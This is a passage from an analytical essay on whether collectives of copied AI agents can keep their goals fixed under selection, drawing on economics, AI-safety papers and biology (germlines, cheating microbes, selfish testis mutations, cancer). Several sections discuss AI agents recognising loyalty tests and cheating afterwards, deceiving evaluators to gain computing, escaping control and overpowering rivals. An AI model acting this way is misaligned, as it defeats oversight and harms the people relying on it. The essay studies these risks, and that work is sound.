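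Hanson suspects that making people more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. Shulman and Millidge do not address this, but the inference is doubtful. Selection within groups favours members who contribute less than they could, so people may be less loyal than would be best for their groups even if more loyalty would not reduce their agility. The argument is also weak for AI systems that do not imitate human brains.

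### Clans of copies

Hanson agrees with a good part of what Shulman predicted, including that copies would trust one another. In *The Age of Em*, all the copies of one person form a clan, which they trust more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Each clan acts as a unit in finance, legal liability, wage negotiations and politics, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. In a passage that a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also predicts that a few clans will dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each product.

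But Hanson expects firms and cities to contain many clans. Emulations usually copy whole teams together, and the members of a team tend to have different sources of information and styles of thinking. Out of clan loyalty, a manager may favour her own copies over better-qualified strangers. Hanson thinks this nepotism would do more harm than family nepotism does today, and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it.

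He bases this partly on history, arguing in an Overcoming Bias post about cooperation and specialisation that farming societies relied heavily on family clans, and that industrial economies had to weaken them so that people would move to cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. In his account, these economies lost some cooperation but gained more from flexibility. The research he collects in another Overcoming Bias piece, *Beware Extended Family*, supports him only in part. Strong family ties are associated with lower trust in people generally, but some research finds that family firms outperform other firms, while other research finds that they do worse if the founding family stays in control and there are few independent directors. Greif and Tabellini's *Cultural and Institutional Bifurcation* traces the different institutions of China and Europe over the past thousand years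 partly to differences in kinship and morality. Those differences persisted for centuries, so competition does not always eliminate clans quickly.

Shulman could answer that nepotism harms a firm because the family and the firm want different things, as when a manager hires an unqualified nephew. A clan that makes up the whole firm and wants it to succeed has no reason to choose the worse candidate. But such a firm must fill every job with copies of one person, and Hanson expects clans to match skills to jobs poorly. If it hires better engineers from another clan, it needs rules again.

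Hanson also argues that values are more uniform within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. If sharing values became easier, he would expect somewhat larger units, but not a single worldwide one. He accepts that if it is worthwhile to train one emulation intensively and copy it for many different jobs, the copies will coordinate a little better because they are alike, but he sees no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

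If Millidge is right that disloyalty limited the size of past organisations, they are a poor guide to how large AI collectives could grow, because none of them could copy its members. But a larger organisation also meets more varied conditions, so it needs more kinds of specialist and more saved states to check. Copying does not remove that limit, which supports Hanson's expectation that the efficient unit would grow without taking over everything.

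Hanson's recent writing adds a reason to let goals differ. Most of his posts in September and October 2026 are about culture and morality, especially cultural drift, which he associates with innovation that lacks feedback. He worries about drift, but he wants new ways to make cultures adapt and does not propose fixing a society's values in place. In an Overcoming Bias post about digital minds, he also rejects the view that all value is lost if their cultures come to differ from ours.

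### Who enforces the rules

Property rights protect an owner only if someone will defend that owner. In *might law save us from uncaring ai*, Assadi argues that a powerful AI might not take a person's property even when the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded whatever the owner could produce with it. The theft would make every other owner afraid of being next. The other 49 American states, for example, could change the constitution and seize about a trillion dollars of property in Alaska. He argues that the main reason they don't is that people everywhere would then be less sure of keeping their property, and would work and invest less. An AI would have a similar reason for restraint, since it too may become obsolete and have to live on what it owns.

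Filan raises the possibility of a chain reaction in which one AI seizes property and the others then have less reason to hold back. If each AI has a 0.5% chance of starting this and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another, much as honeybee workers do by eating one another's eggs.

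Policing fails if one party can overpower all the others. Assadi accepts that his argument would not hold if a single AI surpassed everyone else, or if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property rights. Hanson's confidence in law therefore depends on his claim about how large superorganisms will grow. Courts can restrain superorganisms the size of large firms, but one that made up most of the population could rewrite the law.

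The necessary rules also don't fully exist yet. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering the other. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, but say these rights are "not a panacea". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Building rules for AI agents will therefore take work, though a superorganism would also need most of them to deal with outsiders.

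### What sharing goals costs and what it adds

The disagreement depends on two quantities that neither Shulman nor Hanson measures. The first is how much output a group loses by keeping its agents' goals the same, which depends on how much those goals change as the agents specialise and how much effort it takes to detect the change. The second is how much coordination shared goals add once rules exist. Suppose perfect coordination would raise a group's output by 30%. If contracts and property rights already secure four-fifths of that gain, shared goals can add at most 6 percentage points, and they are worthwhile only if maintaining them lowers output by less than that. If rules secure only two-fifths, shared goals can add up to 18 points. Researchers could estimate the added coordination by giving two groups of agents the same contracts and work, and a common goal to only one of them.

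## The view that selection inside a collective cannot be held off

Shulman and Hanson disagree about how much a collective must give up to keep its agents' goals the same, but both assume that it could do so. A third view is that no collective can do so indefinitely, because if its members copy themselves and the copies vary, some copy will eventually multiply in a way that harms the collective. On this view, resets, loyalty tests and policing can only delay that outcome, much as cancer keeps arising in bodies that have elaborate defences against it.

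A defence can stop cheaters from taking over only if it leaves them no advantage; otherwise it just delays them. Suppose one member in a million is a cheater, and cheaters leave 1% more copies per generation than loyal members. They will make up half the collective after about 1,400 generations. A defence that cuts their advantage to 0.1% delays this to about 13,800 generations but doesn't prevent it. If the defence instead makes cheaters leave 10% fewer copies than loyal members, they never take over. Even if one in 10,000 copies of a loyal member turns out to be a cheater, their share settles at about one in 1,000. The third view therefore requires that no defence can keep cheaters at a disadvantage, not just that new cheaters keep appearing.

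### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will shape AI whenever the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI to meet all three because developers adapt agents to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessor if the company reuses the data and methods. Hendrycks considers the strength of selection the open question, and he expects it to be stronger if agents adapt quickly, vary widely and face intense competition.

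He concludes that selection will favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it to. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will do better whenever an undetected crime would benefit it.

This argument is mainly about harm to humans, which limits what it proves about collectives of AIs. Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms biologists think promote cooperation would lead AIs to help one another and leave people out. Agents return favours only while the other party has something to offer. Kin selection would favour AIs that help similar AIs. Group selection favours a group only if it does better than some of its members could by breaking away, so AIs would gain by dropping human partners who added nothing. He counts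 help between similar AIs as selfish too, because it spreads information they share. These mechanisms would support cooperation within Shulman's superorganisms, whose members are as similar as agents can be.

Other parts of the argument do apply inside a collective. If an AI delegates parts of its goal, its subordinates may protect their own positions, as company departments do. Hendrycks proposes that AIs form a "Leviathan", an alliance that restrains any member trying to dominate the others. This is policing in the biological sense. Like Assadi, Hendrycks accepts that it fails against an agent stronger than all the others combined.

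His most serious point for a collective that relies on loyalty tests is that a test removes only the cheating it detects. Human groups have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because people inclined to cheat restrain themselves when likely to be caught. Similarly, Volkswagen sold cars with software that reduced emissions only during an official test. An agent that could recognise a loyalty test could pass it and cheat afterwards.

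Hendrycks, though, believes companies and states could escape selection if they cooperated closely enough to end the competition that drives it. The claim that no collective can hold off selection among its own members is therefore stronger than his.

### Blind and directed selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has produced both meek, obedient animals and vicious ones, because the result in a domesticated population depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, but a narrower one, limited to blind selection, to predict what it will become.

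Boudry and Friederich distinguish directed from blind selection by who controls reproduction. Selection is directed if intelligent agents choose which variants to copy by their own criteria, even if the variation is random and the agents don't understand how the variants work. Breeders, for example, directed selection without knowing about DNA. Selection is blind if variants spread simply because they are good at spreading. Boudry and Friederich expect selfish traits if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources over many generations. Escape from human control would not by itself make selection blind, because intelligent AIs might direct their own evolution.

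Eörs Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of major transitions, is more worried. He, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels warned in April 2026 that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they propose controlling replication and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to Stuff, they agree that breeder-like control would reduce the danger but think an AI could always escape it. Boudry replied in the same journal that AI is still domesticated. So both sides regard control over copying as decisive.

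A goal-preserving collective that decides which copies to run selects among its members as a breeder does. It can also remove variation, one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses spread without evolving, because nothing introduces variation when they copy themselves. Resets have a similar effect, because a discarded working copy passes on none of its changes. But the collective's checkers are copies too, so unlike a dog breeder they belong to the population under selection, and a checker that favours its own lineage could spread like any other cheater.

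The main objection to the comparison with breeding is that an agent that knows how its selectors choose could hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This answer is weak, because in a large and varied population a few agents may be slightly selfish by chance, which is enough for selection to begin. Their better answer is that deception could evolve only if selfishness built up over many generations without the selectors noticing and responding.

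How well selectors can respond depends on what they measure. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing each design receives. An AI may produce successors worse than itself, so the designs need not improve. But if success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies, average success approaches the highest level any reachable design can achieve. If fooling evaluators earns an AI extra computing, success depends partly on deception, so selection increases both real ability and deceit. Exact copying, which a goal-preserving collective relies on, would then also preserve the best deceivers. Harris suggests rewarding objective results instead of human impressions. The model has no communication between AIs, so it cannot represent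 policing.

Objective measures can also select for the wrong thing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 language-model agents for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it also paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Over ten runs of this market, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that told agents not to show their working saved money but produced wrong answers. In eight of the runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

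Nobody had told the agents how payment worked, so they weren't deliberately exploiting the rule. The same procedure raised accuracy to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, not a statistically significant change. These agents did not work together, so they had no cooperation to exploit. Still, the experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that selection needs little to act, and Boudry and Friederich's claim that the result depends heavily on the selector's criterion.

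### Competition can force risky changes

Competition may force a collective to risk changing its goals even when it knows how to keep them fixed. In the paper that makes the case for superorganisms, Shulman grants that if competition is fierce enough, groups may have to adopt alterations that raise output at some risk of insanity or changed values. He thinks this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

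The risk accumulates with each alteration, as it does over Millidge's chain of successors. Suppose each alteration raises output by 5% and has a 1% chance of changing the members' values without anyone noticing. After 20 alterations, output is 2.65 times what it was, and the chance that the members still have their original values is 82%. A collective could test each alteration thoroughly first. But if testing halved the rate at which it adopted alterations, it would have adopted 10 when its rivals had adopted 20, and its output would be 39% lower than theirs, while in the market that Shulman describes even a 5% lag is fatal.

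Competition between collectives also favours cooperation without favouring goal fidelity. It removes collectives that cheaters have weakened, but if all the members of a collective came to want something new and kept cooperating, the collective would compete as well as before. The argument for goal-preserving collectives depends on selection for both.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that helped to bankrupt it. Competition on safety works because passengers and regulators can see a crash, but a change in an AI collective's values might stay hidden until the collective had outgrown its rivals. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its inner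 workings are opaque.

### A collective without rivals

Shulman proposes that superorganisms unite under a single authority that can end the competition. He thinks they would have to do so before spreading through space, where selection might favour colonists that put nearly all their resources into colonising faster. A collective that had absorbed all its rivals could take as long as it liked to test each change, but it would lose the between-group selection that favours cooperation.

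In the two-group example from the first section, the more cooperative group started with 90% cooperators. If it continued alone with the same payoffs, cooperators would fall below half within about 30 generations, and by then the average member would leave about 12 offspring instead of 13.6. There would be no better group to replace it. Biologists face a similar question about ant supercolonies, whose many nests do not fight one another.

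Deliberate checking may not suppress cheaters as well as competition between groups does, because some cheaters are harder to find than others. Suppose cheaters leave 10% more copies than loyal members. If all cheaters are equally easy to find, a check that finds and deletes one in ten each generation makes them decline. But if one member in a million is a cheater that the check always misses, and its copies inherit whatever hides it, they will make up half the collective after about 145 generations.

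Competition between groups works against cheaters that reduce output even if nobody can identify them, because a group full of them produces less and loses out to other groups. A sole collective could imitate this by running separate divisions and replacing the least productive with copies of the most productive. But the winning divisions might have gained output by giving up something that nobody measured, which is the problem Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated.

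A software collective can also compare a member bit by bit with an archived original, which reveals any change even if nobody knows what cheating looks like. The comparison would have to cover the member's instructions and notes as well as the model, since agents that share a model can still behave differently. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents all ran on one model, yet their average accuracy ended at 10% in one market and 94% in the other. For members that are supposed to stay the same, such comparisons could replace the pressure from rival groups, provided the checkers stay honest. They are much less useful for members that the collective has deliberately improved, because those members should differ from the original, and someone must judge whether their goals have changed along with their skills. The third view therefore applies most strongly to collectives that keep learning.

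### What would refute the view

The view would be false if a collective kept cheaters rare over many generations by internal means alone, with no rival groups and no outside breeder. Its members would have to keep copying themselves and varying, and undetected cheaters would have to benefit from cheating. Researchers could test this by introducing new kinds of cheater and seeing whether their share of the population fell.

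The share of cheaters would have to stay low as well as steady. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users tended to imitate others whose AI assistants had performed better. With moderate selection and continuing mutation, the population fluctuated around an equilibrium and no single type took over. A collective could reach a similar equilibrium with half its members cheating.

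The test would also have to run for many generations. Cheaters that start as one member in a million and have a 1% advantage per generation would make up only about 1.3 in a million after 25 generations, so an experiment that short could easily miss them. Honeybees have kept egg-laying workers rare for far longer, but their colonies also compete with one another, so we can't tell from them what policing alone could achieve.

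## Do bodies cooperate because their cells are copies? Single-cell bottlenecks and germlines

A human body contains trillions of cells. Many keep dividing for decades, and some of the copies are faulty. Even so, most bodies last long enough to reproduce, and animals have been reproducing for more than half a billion years. If no collective could hold off selection among its members, we would expect bodies to fill up with cheating cells. The usual explanation for why they don't is that a body's cells are copies of one another and so have nothing to compete over. Most animals begin as a single cell, and some also set aside, early in development, the few cells that will produce their eggs or sperm.

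### How a single-cell bottleneck works

Suppose 1,000 cells in a body could each found an offspring, and 100 of them carry a mutation that makes a cell do less for the body and divide more. If every offspring starts from one cell, on average nine in ten will consist entirely of normal cells and one in ten entirely of mutants. Inside each offspring, relatedness at that gene is back to 1. Mutants got ahead in the original body by living off cooperative neighbours, but an all-mutant body has none. It works badly and leaves few offspring, so selection between bodies removes the mutation.

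If the parent instead sheds lumps of 100 randomly drawn cells, nearly every lump will contain between 4 and 16 mutants, so the offspring will differ little and selection between them will be weak. In general, if each offspring starts from N randomly drawn cells, only 1/N of the variation at that gene lies between offspring, and the rest is within them. This fraction is also the relatedness at that gene, in the statistical sense that gave 0.64 for the two groups of 100 in the first section. It is 1 for a single founding cell and 0.01 for a lump of 100.

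The difference grows over generations. Suppose one cell in a thousand is a mutant that is twice as likely as a normal cell to end up in an offspring, and a body made only of mutants leaves half as many offspring as a normal one. With a bottleneck, about two offspring in a thousand are wholly mutant, and their descendants' share of the population halves every generation. If offspring start from large lumps of cells instead, almost every lump contains some mutants, and the mutants' share of the cells keeps growing. After ten generations, they make up about half the cells in every body in that line of descent.

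A bottleneck makes a body's cells alike, but they can still differ from their ancestors because the founding cell passes on every mutation its lineage has accumulated. The resets that Shulman proposed for superorganisms do more to prevent this, because they return to a saved state that has been checked. If a collective instead restarted all its members from one working copy, they would all share that copy's goals, even if those goals had drifted.

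### Setting the germline apart

The germline is the cells that can pass genes to offspring, and the soma is the rest of the body. A human skin cell never gives rise to an egg or sperm. If a mutation makes it divide faster, its descendants may spread through the skin, but they die with the body.

A mutation can still reach both the soma and the germline if it arises before the two separate. In the 1980s and 1990s, the biologists Leo Buss and Richard Michod argued that animals evolved early separation, or germline sequestration, because it gives cheaters less time to enter the germline. Buss also suggested how early separation could spread, as Howe and colleagues explain. If a mutation makes cells join the germline sooner, the cells carrying it become germ cells. The offspring inherit the mutation and also separate their germline early, provided it does no other serious harm.

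| Animal | When the germline separates |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a nematode worm | After four cell divisions |
| Sea urchin | Between the third and fourth cell divisions |
| Mouse | About 6.5 days after fertilisation |
| Human | A few weeks after fertilisation |

In humans, the germline separates from the soma after about ten rounds of cell division, according to *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* (Wood and Goriely, 2022). Starting from one cell, ten rounds involve at most 1,023 divisions, while building an adult takes trillions. So fewer than one in a billion of the divisions that build a body happen early enough for a new mutation to enter both soma and germline.

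In some animals, the germline separates permanently from the body's other cells. When researchers removed the germline's founding cells from an eight-cell *C. elegans* embryo or a 16-cell sea urchin embryo, the animal developed normally, but its gonads contained no eggs or sperm because no other cells could replace the ones removed.

The germline also changes more slowly than the rest of the body. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, compared sperm and blood from the same men and found that mutations built up nearly eight times as fast in the blood, for the same length of DNA. Human eggs come from cells that stop dividing before birth. A germline is a little like a saved state, because it keeps a less altered copy of the body's genes out of everyday use. But the cells that make sperm divide about 23 times a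 year throughout adulthood. Wood and Goriely estimate that a 25-year-old's sperm come from a line of about 350 divisions, and a 45-year-old's from about 750. Keeping the germline separate shuts out mutations from the rest of the body, but cells within the germline can still compete with one another.

### Experiments that lower relatedness

Biologists can't easily vary how closely an animal's cells are related, but they can with some fungi and amoebae. The mould *Neurospora crassa* grows as threads that branch and fuse into a network. Nuclei move through the threads, so the units that cooperate or cheat are nuclei rather than cells. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) grew eight lines of a strain whose young colonies fuse with their neighbours, and eight of a mutant strain that cannot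 fuse. Twice a week they moved 1% of each culture's spores to fresh medium, for a total of 31 transfers and about 205 generations. Both strains passed through a bottleneck at every transfer, because each colony grew from one spore. In the strain that could fuse, fusion then mixed nuclei from many spores, which undid the bottleneck's effect.

The lines that could not fuse produced about as many spores at the end as at the start. Output fell in all eight lines that could fuse, on average to a third of its starting level. Each of these eight lines contained cheaters that made few spores when grown alone. One type made about 1/64 as many spores as its ancestor, yet it became more common when the two grew together. When Bastiaans and colleagues paired two of the cheaters with a strain they could not fuse with, the cheaters lost their advantage.

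The same laboratory later sequenced the cheaters' genomes and found that the cheaters in all eight lines had mutations in genes needed for fusion (Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues, 2021, *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*). They can still cheat, which depends on fusion, because normal threads fuse with them. The cheaters' nuclei then do less than their share in the network that gathers food, but end up in more than their share of the threads that bear spores. The laboratory also tested a strain with one of these genes, *soft*, deleted, and found that it increased its share of the mixture only when it made up less than about 30%. Above that, too few threads were starting fusions, and the network broke into pieces. Pieces made up mostly of normal nuclei then produced more spores than the rest.

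Six of the eight cheaters had mutations in *soft*, but the strain that could not fuse started with *soft* disabled. Its lines could not evolve the most common way of cheating because every nucleus already had the mutation, so their steady output in the original experiment is weaker evidence for the importance of relatedness than it first appears. The pairing test doesn't have this problem because it used the same cheaters and varied only whether they could fuse with their partner.

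The results also show that cooperation can be damaged without collapsing. When Bastiaans and colleagues ran the experiment for ten more transfers, cheaters took over one of the fusing lines completely but made up only 5% to 38% of each of the other seven. Types with low spore output also appeared in three of the lines that could not fuse, and reached 53% in one. Bastiaans and colleagues did not test whether these types were cheating, but suggest they may have lived off substances leaking from their neighbours.

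The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gives similar results. Its cells live alone in the soil until they starve, then gather into a fruiting body. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the others off the ground as spores. A cell cheats if it avoids becoming part of the stalk. In 2011, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues started 24 lines from one strain and, in each of 31 rounds, spread a million spores on a fresh plate, mixing them thoroughly so that a new mutant would usually have normal cells as neighbours. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31% of the amoebae in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies by themselves, and in the worst line 69% could not.

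The amoebae might have lost the ability to fruit for another reason, such as feeding better as single cells. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, tested this in lines that they never let form fruiting bodies. Amoebae that could not fruit hardly increased in these lines, so their advantage must arise when cells gather, and it probably comes from cheating. Walker and colleagues also sequenced the 2011 lines and found single-letter DNA changes in 29 genes. Of these, 28 had only one such change. The other, *grlG*, had ten, plus five larger changes, so selection had evidently favoured breaking it.

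Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues had no matching lines at high relatedness, so the comparison has to come from wild populations. The average relatedness in wild fruiting bodies is about 0.98, and according to Walker and colleagues, nobody has found a wild cheater that cannot fruit by itself. Relatedness can also affect which strains succeed for reasons other than cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. One strain came to dominate all twelve populations at high relatedness and three strains did at low relatedness, but cheating did not account for the difference.

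These experiments are good evidence that cooperation decays when genetically different cells keep mixing. They are weaker evidence that an animal needs a single-cell bottleneck in every generation, because an animal that grows from a bud or a fragment still gets all its cells from one parent.

### Animals that do without

Many animals reproduce without a single-cell bottleneck. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, grows a new individual on its side every few days and reproduces sexually only occasionally. It doesn't set a germline apart either, since its adult stem cells produce both body cells and germ cells. Some starfish can regrow lost gonads. Asexual strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which laboratories have kept for decades, reproduce only by splitting in two. Howe and colleagues report that open conflict among cells nevertheless seems to be rare in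 such animals, and that the asexual flatworms appear to function as well as the sexual ones. This suggests that bottlenecks and sequestered germlines are not the only things that prevent cells from cheating.

In the one well-documented case in these animals, neighbouring colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse and share a blood supply. After fusion, some strains stop building the shared body and survive only as stem cells in the blood and as cells in the gonads. The other strain then builds and feeds a body that produces their offspring. Theory predicts this when mixing lowers relatedness. Most organisms that can fuse have a recognition system that rejects all but close relatives, which suggests that such parasites have often been a danger.

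Perhaps *Hydra* and the flatworms seem to have little trouble with cheating cells only because nobody has looked hard enough. Howe and colleagues say there is little evidence on selection among cells in these animals. They also say that the asexual flatworms they discuss carry more mitochondrial variety within each individual than sexual ones do. This variety gives selection more differences to act on.

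Chance also separates mutant cells from normal ones, though more slowly than a single-cell bottleneck does. Suppose each bud starts from ten stem cells drawn at random. Two cells in a bud then have a one in ten chance of descending from the same founder. After ten generations of budding, the chance that they have shared a founder at some point is 65%. With 1,000 founding cells, it would be only 1%. Budding from a few cells can therefore have much of the same effect as a bottleneck, and an occasional sexual generation, which starts from one cell, would remove the remaining mixture. Some simple models suggest that even rare bottlenecks are enough to stop lines of selfish cells from persisting.

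A broader comparison also suggests that animals do not need a single-cell bottleneck in every generation. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae, allowing for how closely they were related. Lineages that always start from a single cell had neither more cells nor more cell types than those that can also bud or split. Lineages that separate the germline early did have more cell types for their size, but this pattern disappeared when animals were excluded. One group of algae also separates its germline early but shows no similar increase. Early separation might help animals by reducing conflict or by freeing other cells to specialise, but the comparison does not show which.

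### Mitochondria and the origin of the germline

Many organisms manage without a sequestered germline, so conflict may not be the reason others have one. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, point out that the single-cell bottleneck undermines Buss's argument. A selfish mutant has only one generation to exploit other cells, because when a new body grows from a mutant cell, every cell in it carries the mutation. They doubt that such a brief threat could have driven the evolution of the germline.

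They trace it to mitochondria, which have DNA of their own and which most animals inherit only from the mother. In their model, a cell's fitness depends on how many of its M mitochondria are mutants (m):

fitness = 1 − (m/M)²

A cell with 20% mutant mitochondria loses only 4% of its fitness, while one with 60% loses 36%. At each division, the mitochondria double and the cell splits them at random between its two daughters. More divisions cause more copying errors, but also more variation, so some eggs end up with very few mutants by chance, and selection among the offspring can favour those eggs.

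Radzvilavicius and colleagues compared eggs set aside after three divisions with eggs formed from adult tissue after ten. The later eggs do better if mitochondrial copying errors are rare, because the benefit of extra variation outweighs the harm from a few more errors. Setting eggs aside early is better when copying errors are common relative to other damage. On this account, plants, sponges and corals never needed a sequestered germline because their mitochondria are copied accurately. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that errors became more common when animals began to hunt one another, since an active life wears out tissues and makes cells divide more. Buss's explanation for plants was instead that rigid walls hold their cells in place, so a cheating cell can't spread far.

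The mitochondrial account fits a fact that the conflict account doesn't explain, which is that egg-forming cells stop dividing early while sperm-forming cells never stop. We would expect this difference if setting germline cells aside early protects mitochondria, because fathers rarely pass mitochondria on. But men also need to make enormous numbers of sperm, which might be enough to explain the difference. The model's mutation rates and numbers of divisions are also illustrative, so it shows that mitochondria could have driven the change but doesn't establish that they did.

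The objection to Buss is also weaker than it seems. A mutant that gets into many eggs or sperm lowers the parent's reproductive success, even if the offspring that inherit it leave no descendants. Separating the germline early would reduce that loss. The explanations are also compatible. If Bourke is right that the first bodies were too small for conflict, the germline could have evolved for some other reason and become useful against cheaters once bodies grew large.

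### Selfish mutations in the testis

Human testes provide the clearest example of cheating that a bottleneck and a sequestered germline fail to prevent. Doctors have known for over a century that older fathers are more likely to have children with certain rare genetic disorders, including achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, and Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early. Most disorders caused by new mutations become steadily more common with the father's age, because copying errors accumulate, but these few, called paternal-age-effect disorders, rise much more steeply. The mutations come almost entirely from unaffected fathers, who are on average two to seven years older than other fathers. Some of the mutations occur up to 1,000 times more often than ordinary copying errors would produce.

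Wood and Goriely describe the cause as selfish selection. A stem cell in the testis acquires a mutation in a gene that controls its growth. The mutation helps the cell outcompete its neighbours, and its descendants spread along one of the tubes in which sperm form, so the share of the man's sperm carrying the mutation grows each year. If one of these sperm fertilises an egg, the child has the mutation in every cell, and the growth signal that helped the stem cell disrupts the embryo's development. In *Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes*, Maher, Ralph and colleagues (2018) found that such mutations are widespread in the testes of older men. The stem cell is a cheater by this reference's definition, though nearly all of the harm falls on the child rather than the father.

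Until recently, researchers could study only a handful of the genes involved. In a 2025 study, Neville and colleagues sequenced 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75, using a method accurate enough to detect a mutation in a single sperm. They identified 40 genes in which mutations help stem cells spread, 31 of them new. At age 30, about 2% of sperm carried a mutation likely to cause disease, compared with the 0.7% expected from copying errors alone. By age 70, the share was 4.5%, compared with an expected 1.6% from copying errors alone.

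Seplyarskiy, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Hotspots of human mutation point to clonal expansions in spermatogonia*, looked at 54,715 families with a child affected by a rare condition. They searched for new mutations that were too frequent to be explained by chance or by the study's focus on affected families. They also identified 40 genes, 11 of which passed the strictest test in the sperm data too. On average, selfish selection made mutations that disable these genes about 17 times as common in sperm as they would otherwise be, and mutations that overactivate them about 500 times as common.

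Selfish mutations in sperm are still a minor source of inherited disease. Neville, Neuser and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, sequenced the sperm of 127 men whose children had developmental disorders. The share of sperm with a known selfish mutation rose from 0.35% at age 30 to 2.0% at 60, about the same as in other men. These mutations made up roughly 18% of the disease-causing mutations in the men's sperm. Other rare mutations, which accumulate with age, made up 74%, and the remaining 8% arose when the fathers were embryos.

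The later fate of these mutations is good evidence that bottlenecks work. In 31 of the genes that the 2025 study identified, mutations that disable the gene were between 3 and 50 times as common in sperm as expected, but in 27 of the 31 they were rarer than expected in the general population. Mutations in these 27 genes spread among the cells of the testis, but selection removes them once people inherit them in every cell. In the other four genes, the mutations were more common than expected in the general population, apparently because they do too little harm for selection to remove them as fast as the testes supply them.

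### How much sameness explains

Ordinary cells give up so much for the body because they share the same genes. In developing mice and flies, weaker cells die and stronger ones replace them. Howe and colleagues call this competition without conflict, because a cell that dies loses nothing, in evolutionary terms, if a stronger cell with the same genes survives. The same reasoning applies to the trillions of cells that leave no descendants outside the body.

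But the cells of an adult are not exact copies. Neville and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a blood cell gains about 20 mutations a year, or about 1,000 by age 50. Most have no effect, but one that helps its cell multiply at the body's expense can spread, as happened with the *Pseudomonas* mutants described in the first section.

Competition between bodies helps remove such mutants. A bottleneck gathers the cheaters into bodies of their own, but this removes them only if those bodies leave fewer offspring, which is why mutations in the four exceptional genes persist.

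A bottleneck also acts only once a generation, which in humans means about every 30 years. Between bottlenecks, a cheating cell can divide hundreds of times, and a tumour can kill the body long before the next one. Large, long-lived animals therefore need ways to restrain mutant cells during their lifetimes, however alike their cells were at the start.

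## How bodies contain cancer, and what it costs them

A single-cell bottleneck cannot stop new cheaters from arising during an animal's lifetime. Bentley, Yates and colleagues point out in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* (2022) that cheaters will eventually appear at any mutation rate above zero. In animals they can grow into cancer, and Millidge foresees the same danger for large AI minds.

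### Cancer as cheating

Cells in a body cooperate by limiting their own division, dying when they should, doing specialised work, sharing food and oxygen, and maintaining the material around them. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as a breakdown of these kinds of cooperation. Tumour cells keep dividing, survive signals that should kill them, draw blood vessels towards themselves and dissolve the tissue that holds them in place. Aktipis and colleagues looked for similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, and found masses of cells that had failed to specialise properly in every form of multicellular life.

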